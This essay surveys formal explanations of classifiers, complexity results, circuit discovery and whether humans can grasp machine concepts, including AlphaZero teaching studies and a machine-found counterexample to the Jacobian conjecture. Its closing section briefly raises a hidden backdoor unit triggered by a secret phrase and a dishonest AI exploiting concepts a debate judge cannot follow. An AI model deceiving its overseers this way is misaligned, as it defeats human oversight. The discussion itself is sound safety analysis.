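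Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. For example, Victoria's holiday in the Canary Islands explains her tan unless it was cloudy there and she went to a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

### Explaining an image label

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply a revised version of this definition to images. Their causal model has a variable for each pixel and one for the label. A set of pixels explains the label "cat" if two conditions hold with high enough probability: giving those pixels the same values in other images would produce "cat", and at least one of those pixels belongs to a minimal set of pixels that one could change to remove the label. One image can have several explanations, such as the cat's ears and nose, or its tail and hind paws.

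The label "no tumour" on a brain scan is harder to explain. Tumours are so rare that almost any scan with a given value in one pixel will get this label, so a single pixel could count as an excellent explanation. Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but consider only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and require probabilities very close to 1. An explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would be enough. Existing tools can't produce such explanations, because they rank pixels by importance and a tumour could be anywhere.

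The choice of images is therefore part of the question, much like van Fraassen's contrast class.

### What the inputs leave out

These definitions specify what is to be explained, what explains it and how to refute the explanation. An application that has the values named in a sufficient reason but gets a different decision refutes that reason. But the definitions usually don't depend on the model's internals. Two networks that compute the same function have the same sufficient reasons for every decision, even if one uses the "clock" algorithm for modular addition and the other uses the "pizza" algorithm.

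Explanations that ignore a model's internals can also credit the wrong inputs. John Jones, from the earlier example, is a man who takes birth-control pills. In a model where pregnancy is impossible for anyone who is male or takes the pill, "takes the pill" is as good a sufficient reason as "is male" for why he can't get pregnant. It also satisfies Chockler and Halpern's definition, because changing both facts would make pregnancy possible.

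To get the right answer, we have to add a variable for whether the pill prevented ovulation. In Mr Jones, it did not. If we keep that variable at its actual value and change only his sex, pregnancy becomes possible. Being male is then a cause by itself, and the pill is no longer part of any minimal cause. The general definition can use such intermediate variables, but the version for image classifiers has only pixels and a label.

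Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, apply sufficient reasons to the last hidden layer instead of the input. They look for a minimal set of units in that layer whose activations guarantee the label, whatever values between 0 and 1 the other units take. Such a set is easy to find because the final layer, like the loan model, computes a weighted sum. But the set doesn't explain how the earlier layers computed those activations, and it has to allow for some combinations of activations that no real picture might produce.

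### Easy and hard problems

Ana's case was easy because only 16 different applications are possible. With 50 questions there would be about 10¹⁵, and nobody could check them all. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into complexity classes according to how the work grows with the size of the problem:

- P contains problems that a program can always solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the size, such as n³ rather than 2ⁿ.
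- NP contains problems where every "yes" has a short proof that one can check quickly. An example is "Could changing at most three answers reverse the decision?" The changed application is the proof.
- coNP contains problems where every "no" has such a proof. An example is "Is this a sufficient reason?" One counterexample proves that it isn't.
- Σ₂ᵖ, on the next level of what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems that ask whether something exists that works in every case. An example is "Is there a sufficient reason with at most three inputs?" Even if someone proposes the right three, confirming them is a coNP problem.

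A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The same terms apply to the other classes. The results below assume that the classes differ, as most computer scientists believe.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out the classes for three kinds of model:

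| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

In a linear model like the bank's, one can rank the inputs by how strongly they push towards the actual decision, then add them in that order until the decision is certain. For Ana, the first input is enough. In a decision tree, which applies one test at a time and branches on the result, one can easily check whether a given set of inputs is enough by following the branches that remain open. Finding the smallest such set is hard because there are so many sets to choose from. In a neural network, both checking a set and finding the smallest one are hard.

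Barceló and colleagues propose calling one kind of model more interpretable than another if questions like these are easier to answer for it. This definition agrees with the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question. For example, counting the ways to complete a half-filled application that lead to approval is easy for a tree, but not for a linear model.

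Finding a reason close to the smallest size is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, extend the hardness results to continuous inputs, such as the brightness of a pixel. They also prove that for n inputs, it is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard to guarantee a reason within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest size. They instead train networks to output a short sufficient reason with each decision. During training, the network runs a second time with the inputs outside the proposed reason changed, and is penalised if its decision changes. This makes reasons quick to obtain, but the training only tests them on some changes to the other inputs and does not prove that they hold for all changes.

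### Only realistic inputs

By definition, a sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur. Suppose Cara has a steady income and a home, so the model approves her. She needs both for her 3 points. But if every homeowner who applies to this bank has a steady income, then "owns a home" is sufficient alone among realistic applications. This reason is shorter, but it omits the income that earned Cara most of her points. Considering only realistic applications can therefore hide which inputs the model uses.

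With images, restricting explanations to realistic inputs often seems necessary. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, describe a decision tree that tells pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. A few pixels may guarantee the answer "0" for every picture of a digit, yet fail if someone fills in the remaining pixels with part of a cat. A second model that detects unrealistic inputs can exclude such pictures. But recognising a realistic picture is usually harder than telling a 0 from a 1, and may require a deep network. Amir, Bassan and Katz prove that the more complex detector then determines how hard it is to find an explanation. For the tree in their example, finding a minimal sufficient reason goes from P to NP-hard.

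### Reasons that cover every applicant

A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values determine the decision for every applicant. For the bank's model, the set is income, home and guarantor. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of every input for which changing that input alone could change some applicant's decision.

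This uniqueness makes global reasons easier to find than local ones for decision trees and networks. For a tree, finding the smallest reason is NP-complete locally but in P globally. In linear models the opposite happens, and a problem that is in P for local reasons becomes coNP-complete for global ones. If all the weights are whole numbers, an input worth 1 point matters only if some combination of the others falls exactly 1 point short of approval, and checking whether such a combination exists can be very hard.

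The minimal global reason is often uninformative, because nearly every input affects the decision for someone. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore treat local and global reasons together and require only that the decision stay the same with at least a chosen probability. Under this requirement, local and global reasons behave very differently. Adding an input to a local reason can make the decision less certain. Suppose each answer on the loan form is equally likely to be yes or no. Ben has an income but no home or guarantor, so the model refuses him. The model refuses five-eighths of all possible applicants but only a quarter of those with an income, so adding Ben's income to the reason lowers the probability of refusal from five-eighths to a quarter.

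Bassan and colleagues prove that an average over all applicants never falls in this way when another input is included. For example, two random applicants get the same decision with probability 0.53, which rises to 0.81 if they give the same answer about income. We can therefore start with all the inputs and drop one at a time while the average stays high enough. Once no single input can be dropped, no smaller subset of the remaining inputs is enough either. With probabilities taken from a fixed dataset, this method finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks.

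This helps an auditor but not Ben. If the required average is 0.8, income alone counts as a global reason, even though having an income makes a refusal like his less likely.

Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that everyone with a given outcome must meet. For example, a bank's model might require a steady income for every approval. If it also required applicants to be male, that condition would reveal a bias. Checking such a condition is fast for linear models and decision trees, but coNP-complete for neural networks.

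### Finding circuits

Explanations based on a network's internals can also be hard to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find a small circuit that gives the network's answer by itself. For one input, checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one below a given size is NP-hard. Some related problems are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and many of the problems are also hard to solve approximately.

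They did find an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. One can find it by lining up the neurons and removing them from one end. The whole network gives the right answer and an empty one does not, so at some point removing one more neuron makes the answer wrong. Repeatedly halving the range locates such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests.

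Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how weak this standard is. Their toy network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and six components. With ⊕ for exclusive or, the components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Combining all six by exclusive or gives x₂. Four circuits that also give x₂ meet increasingly strict standards:

| Components kept | Standard met |
|---|---|
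| The first five | Removing a certain one breaks the circuit |
| The first three | Removing any one breaks it |
| The second and fourth | Removing any one or more breaks it |
| The first | No working circuit is smaller |

The circuit with three components looks minimal if one removes them singly, but both copies of x₁ can go together.

Hadad and colleagues also found circuits with proven guarantees in image networks that researchers commonly use to test verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output. They ran the circuit alongside the whole network and used a verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a region around the chosen images. Circuits found by testing only samples failed this check even for tiny changes to the images.

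### What hardness means for a trained network

These successes don't contradict the hardness results, which concern the worst case. Barceló and colleagues' proofs rely on the fact that networks can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) turns a 0 into a 1 and vice versa, and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone could therefore build a network in which finding a counterexample to a proposed reason means solving a very difficult logic puzzle.

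Training may never produce a network like that. The theorems rule out a method that is fast and correct for every network, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Calautti and colleagues point out that programs for solving logical formulas often do very well on problems in these classes. Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by arguing that researchers don't yet know which special properties of trained networks they could rely on. That seems reasonable, and it is also a reason to ask what guarantees a fast method lacks. For instance, it may miss the smallest explanation or fail on inputs that nobody tested.

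The cost of finding an explanation is also different from the cost of understanding it. In a large network, it might take an enormous search to discover that "no steady income" guarantees a refusal, but anyone can understand the result. A printout of every multiplication takes almost no effort to produce and is nearly useless to read. Even a linear model may need thousands of inputs in its smallest sufficient reason, which a computer can find quickly but no applicant could take in. (The proposed "explanatory complexity classes" group intelligences by whether they could understand one another, and are a different idea from P and NP.)

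Checking an explanation can also take a lot of computation. If the bank tells Ana that an income and a guarantor would be enough, one run of the model on the changed application will show whether that is true. If it tells her that nobody without a steady income can get a loan, she may have to trust the bank, because the model could still approve such an applicant in a case she hasn't thought of.

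## Whether people could understand everything that matters in a network

Ana can follow the reason for her refusal because it concerns incomes, homes and guarantors. A network might instead base its decisions on properties that people have no words for and have never thought about. If no explanation could convey those properties to anyone, people would not understand the network even if they were given a correct account of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that such cases are rare or absent the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think interpretability depends on its being true.

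### What the principle claims

Let C_M be the set of concepts a machine has and C_H the set that people understand. People may be able to learn some of the concepts that are in C_M but not in C_H. For example, someone who has never played chess doesn't know what a fork is, but can learn in a minute that it means attacking two pieces at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term alien concepts, C_A, for those that matter to the machine's computation and that people could not understand through any explanation.

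The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for any intelligence's behaviour, provided the intelligence has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form. They also leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined and ask other researchers to define it and supply the proof. The rough idea is that intelligences in the same class could understand one another.

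The principle can't be refuted until someone defines the classes, because a defender could assign any incomprehensible network to a different class. Defining a class as "whatever people can understand" would make the principle true by definition. Understanding also seems to produce a ranking rather than a set of classes, since people understand a good deal about the network that adds, but it understands nothing about people. The weak form has the further problem that understanding can shrink along a series of intelligences. If each understands 90% of what matters in the next, and the losses multiply, the first understands 81% of what matters in the third and less than half of what matters in the eighth.

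### How short an explanation should be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one quantitative hint in an appendix, that the length of the explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters (the weights and constants set during training) and should not depend on the number of inputs. The first condition can naturally be read as requiring L(N)/N to approach zero as N grows, where L(N) is the length of the explanation for a network with N parameters. The second excludes a table with an entry for every input.

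This condition applies only to a series of ever larger networks, so it can't be used to judge whether an explanation of any particular network is short enough. It also allows very long explanations. The quantity N/log₂ N grows more slowly than N, but for a trillion parameters it comes to about 25 billion bits. At ten bits per English word, that is 2.5 billion words, which would take 19 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

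A short description may also explain very little. The network that learned to add modulo 113 has more than 200,000 parameters. The training program, the rule for choosing the training pairs, and the random seed are enough to specify all of them. Anyone who reran the program on the same kind of machine would get the same network. Making the network ten times wider changes one number in this description, so it easily meets both conditions. Yet it doesn't mention circles or angles, and a reader would learn nothing from it about how the network adds.

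A more useful definition would refer to what people can do. For instance, a network could count as understandable if a trained specialist, given the explanation, a computer and a fixed number of hours, could predict the results of most new interventions. Researchers could test this, though they would have to choose the time limit, the interventions and the pass mark.

### What counting rules out

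Most possible networks have no short description at all. There is one description of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which makes 2^L − 1 descriptions shorter than L bits. A network with N parameters of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible settings. The proportion of settings with a description shorter than L bits is therefore less than

2^(L − bN).

For example, 1,000 parameters of 8 bits each take 8,000 bits to write out. Fewer than one in a million of their possible settings has a description more than 20 bits shorter than that.

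So the principle can only be about trained networks that have learned to generalise instead of memorising random answers, which is how Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend it.

Counting settings exaggerates the difficulty, however, because different settings can compute the same function. There are about 2^3,875 ways to reorder the adding network's 512 neurons, along with their weights, without changing any output. A network with two yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output computes one of only 16 functions, however many parameters it has, so four bits are enough to specify which. Explaining how the network computes that function may take far more bits, since settings that give the same answers can work as differently as the clock and pizza algorithms seemed to.

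### Theorems about the limits of explanation

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to derive general limits from such considerations. The main tool is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes a function f. Rao treats an explanation of a model f as a second function g that approximates f, and counts g as understandable if K(g) is at most some threshold k.

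The central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on some input. This follows almost at once from the definitions. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model's function, so that function would be just as simple. The theorem is about the complexity of this function, not the number of weights. A one-line program gives the same answers as the adding network, so the theorem allows that program as a perfect explanation of those answers. It would be behaviourally faithful, which is all Rao's definition requires, but it would leave out how the network gets the answers.

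Another of Rao's theorems shows that a function assigning a random yes or no to every string of n bits has, with high probability, no short explanation that is even roughly right. The proof establishes that every explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao states this for explanations up to nearly the table's full length, which can't be right. If the table has 1,024 entries, one can store 768 of them and, for the other 256, always give the answer that is more common among them. At most 128 answers, or an eighth, are then wrong, and the description is still about a quarter shorter than the table.

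Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output can't change much when the inputs change slightly. One can approximate such a function by dividing the possible inputs into small cells and listing one value for each. If the output never changes by more than the distance the input moves, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, 64 cells are enough for two inputs between 0 and 1, and about 1.1 trillion are enough for ten. A shorter explanation might still exist. Rao gives a theorem that the explanation must be long, but as stated it covers every smooth function, including one that always outputs 3, which has a short, exact description. At most, some smooth functions need long explanations, and nobody has shown that trained networks are among them.

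Rao concludes from results like these that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people understand, and negligible error. This is unsurprising if there is a fixed limit on what people can understand, since unrestricted capabilities would include functions too complicated for them. But regulators often want an explanation of one decision, and Rao accepts that explanations restricted to a small region can be much simpler.

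All these limits concern length, and a long explanation can still consist entirely of concepts people understand. Nobody can shorten or memorise a phone book with a million random numbers, but each entry is easy to understand.

### Universal computers and universal explainers

Alan Turing proved that a universal computer can simulate any other, given a description of it and enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for a similar result in which an explanatorily universal intelligence could understand any other intelligence in its explanatory complexity class.

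The idea comes from David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are already universal explainers. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can. Deutsch concludes that another intelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can get more of both by using machines. He thinks that expecting something to remain incomprehensible even with those machines is much like believing in the supernatural.

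In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to something if the ways that mind forms concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. A monkey, for example, will not understand electrons however long it thinks about them. McGinn suspected that people are similarly unable to understand how the brain produces consciousness. They might also be unable to understand some networks.

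Being able to simulate something doesn't settle the matter in Deutsch's favour. Someone could work through a language model with 175 billion weights by hand, though at one multiplication a second it would take about 5,500 years to use each weight once. They would then have a record of every multiplication and still not know why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Some critics replied that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they do, that doesn't help interpretability, which requires the person to understand.

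Deutsch could answer that understanding is also a computation, so a brain that can run any program could run the one that amounts to understanding. But one can load any program into a universal computer, whereas people acquire ideas through perception, conversation and practice, and McGinn doubts that these can lead to every idea.

McGinn's comparison with monkeys is not decisive either, because monkeys have no notation. People use symbols and simpler cases to reason about things they can't picture. The best account of the network that multiplies shuffles of five cards uses five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Nobody can picture these points, but someone who has followed the version with three cards and a triangle can understand what they do.

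Physics is the most impressive example of people acquiring strange concepts. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, Vaintrob compares the physical world to an alien computer that people have largely worked out, even though almost all their early ideas about waves, particles, space and time were wrong. They did not need to start with the right concepts. From 1900 to 1925, physicists used rules about electron orbits that they knew did not make sense, and gradually turned them into quantum mechanics.

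A commenter replied that physics may be easy because data are practically unlimited and theories are easy to check. Vaintrob thinks that both advantages are even greater for networks, but that the workings of a transformer are messier and less likely to have an elegant mathematical description. The physics we know is also subject to a selection effect, because it consists of the parts that people managed to understand.

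### Concepts that networks share with us

People would have little to learn if networks developed human concepts anyway. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two claims. The first, universality of learned concepts, is that all neural systems develop the same concepts once they are large enough, perhaps given the same environment or task. The second, universality of learnable concepts, is only that people could understand a machine's concepts given the right explanation. This second claim restates Explanatory Optimism.

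They hold that the first claim implies the second, but this is true only if human brains are large enough too. If networks converged on the same concepts only at scales beyond the human brain, they would share them with one another but not with us. Finding that large networks resemble each other is therefore weaker evidence for the second claim than finding that they resemble people.

Chess provides some evidence of the more useful kind. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed during training.

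Later work suggests that the overlap has limits. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the result doesn't show that they are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because it doesn't show what has taken the place of the familiar concepts or whether a chess player could learn it.

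How much a machine's concepts overlap with ours may depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a very advanced system would probably still recognise dogs by roughly the features people use, because there may be no better way. Theoretical concepts may overlap less, because people have replaced their ideas about fundamental physics several times since ancient Greece but have hardly changed their idea of a dog. A system that surpassed human scientists would have the same reasons to replace our theoretical concepts, since others may be more useful or the world may be very unlike our current picture of it. There may also be several equally good ways to divide the world into concepts, and a machine with different needs might use a different one.

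The essay compares our position to that of people in the year 500 meeting a modern physicist with a bag of electronics. Those people would have been baffled, but students now learn the physics behind such devices in a few years. The comparison therefore supports the claim that machines will have concepts we lack, but not the claim that we can't learn them.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) also reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to think as we do. They accept that the gap between how models and people think may have seemed to narrow while models were catching up with people, but they expect it to widen as models surpass them. As an early sign, they point to meaningless edits to a prompt that drastically change a model's answer for reasons nobody can follow.

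### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts also comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from ones it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and filtered the candidates in two ways:

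1. They checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They checked whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, so that it was likely to be new to people. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Seventeen or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. Four grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total.

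| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four improved. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level.

The scores correspond to gains of only five, three, two and one puzzles if the puzzles were divided equally among the phases. The study also had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. The players may also have learned to expect unusual moves without grasping any particular concept.

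The filtering matters more for Explanatory Optimism. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts they could teach, so it made sense to discard those that even another network couldn't learn from examples. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some new machine concepts are learnable, but it can't show that most are. Many of the discarded directions may have been noise, but an opponent of the principle would want to test any that were real concepts that matter to AlphaZero's play.

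The experiment also illustrates how hard it would be to prove that a concept is alien, meaning that no explanation could convey it. No experiment can try every possible explanation, so if the grandmasters had learned nothing, the researchers could have blamed the examples, the short time or the lack of a verbal explanation.

### Giving machine concepts names

Chess players discuss forks and pins easily because they have words for them. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for AI too, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. Researchers could also use a new word as a reminder that a model's version of a familiar concept may differ from theirs. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write the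 concept as sentiment_M, with M for machine, until someone found out how far it matched the human idea of sentiment.

As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word, using examples of preferred and rejected responses. One word controlled the length of a response, and another made responses more varied. They used a third, which stood for the model's own concept of a good response, to explore that concept.

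This shows that people can use a word in ordinary sentences to refer to something in a model. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the speaker understands what the word refers to. Someone could successfully use the word for a good response for years without knowing what the model looks for in one, much as people use "gluon" without knowing any physics.

Their argument is more modest than their title, which suggests that present-day language is inadequate. They concede that existing words might be able to describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. They compare this to having to describe a house in full every time one wants to mention it. If they are right, machine concepts are inconvenient to discuss without new words, which is compatible with even the strong form of Explanatory Optimism.

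### Digesting a machine's counterexample

In July 2026, mathematicians had to make sense of a surprising counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which came from work with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. Such a map is locally invertible if points close together always go to different places. The conjecture was that a map that is locally invertible everywhere must be invertible as a whole, so that no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

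A short calculation is enough to check the counterexample. It shows that the map is locally invertible everywhere and sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with a computer proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

But the calculation does not explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) says that it looks like "a massive miracle". For a typical map of this kind, about 1,300 quantities would have to be zero, but each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

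Tao explains most of the apparent miracle by starting with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one, so the map from the two factors to their product is not invertible as a whole. But suppose we know roughly which linear factor we started with, and it is not repeated in the quadratic. If the cubic changes slightly, each root moves only slightly, so we can still tell which root came from the linear factor. If we also rule out rescaling the factors, such as doubling one and halving the other, the map is locally invertible.

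The rest of the argument cuts this map down to three dimensions. For a suitable choice of cut, the pairs of factors form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, though not obviously so. Tao confirms this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but left its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients as well, apart from trivial changes of variable.

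This is encouraging for anyone who worries that people will be unable to understand what machines discover. A day after the announcement, mathematicians had an account they could use to see why the result holds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that interpretability will let people learn what models have learned, and in this case people did so without examining the model's internals.

For the same reason, the case provides little evidence about whether people can understand networks. Tao explains the map, not how Claude Fable arrived at it. The model may have used polynomial multiplication, a long search guided by hints that nobody has identified, or something else. People can understand an output without understanding the process that produced it.

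### Whether interpretability needs the principle

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the weak form as essential. They think that if someone refuted it, researchers should consider working on something else. But the important question is not always whether people can understand most of a network's behaviour.

It is unclear how to measure whether people understand "most" of a network. One suggestion is to use the proportion of variance explained, but such a measure can be too easy to satisfy. Vaintrob noted that a table of which words tend to follow short sequences accounts for most of a language model's improvement over random weights. By that standard, we could understand most of a model's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about how it reasons.

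Some uses of interpretability need much less than the weak form. To stop CLIP from misclassifying an apple because of a paper label, an engineer needs to understand the units that respond to written words. The repair could succeed even if nine-tenths of CLIP's other concepts were incomprehensible to people, because the engineer can measure whether it harms the model's other abilities without understanding those concepts.

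Other uses need a more complete understanding. Understanding 99% of a network isn't enough to rule out hidden dangerous behaviour if the remaining 1% includes a unit that responds to a secret phrase. For this purpose, a few alien concepts in a part of the network that could cause such behaviour would matter more than thousands in the part that recognises breeds of dog.

People might also oversee a network without understanding all its concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that alien concepts would probably prevent people from tracing a system's reasoning directly but might interfere less with automated methods. One of these is debate, in which AI systems argue about a question and a person judges. The judge wouldn't need to understand everything the systems know, but would need to follow enough of the argument to recognise a false claim. A dishonest system would have an advantage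 wherever the decisive point depended on a concept that nobody could explain to the judge.
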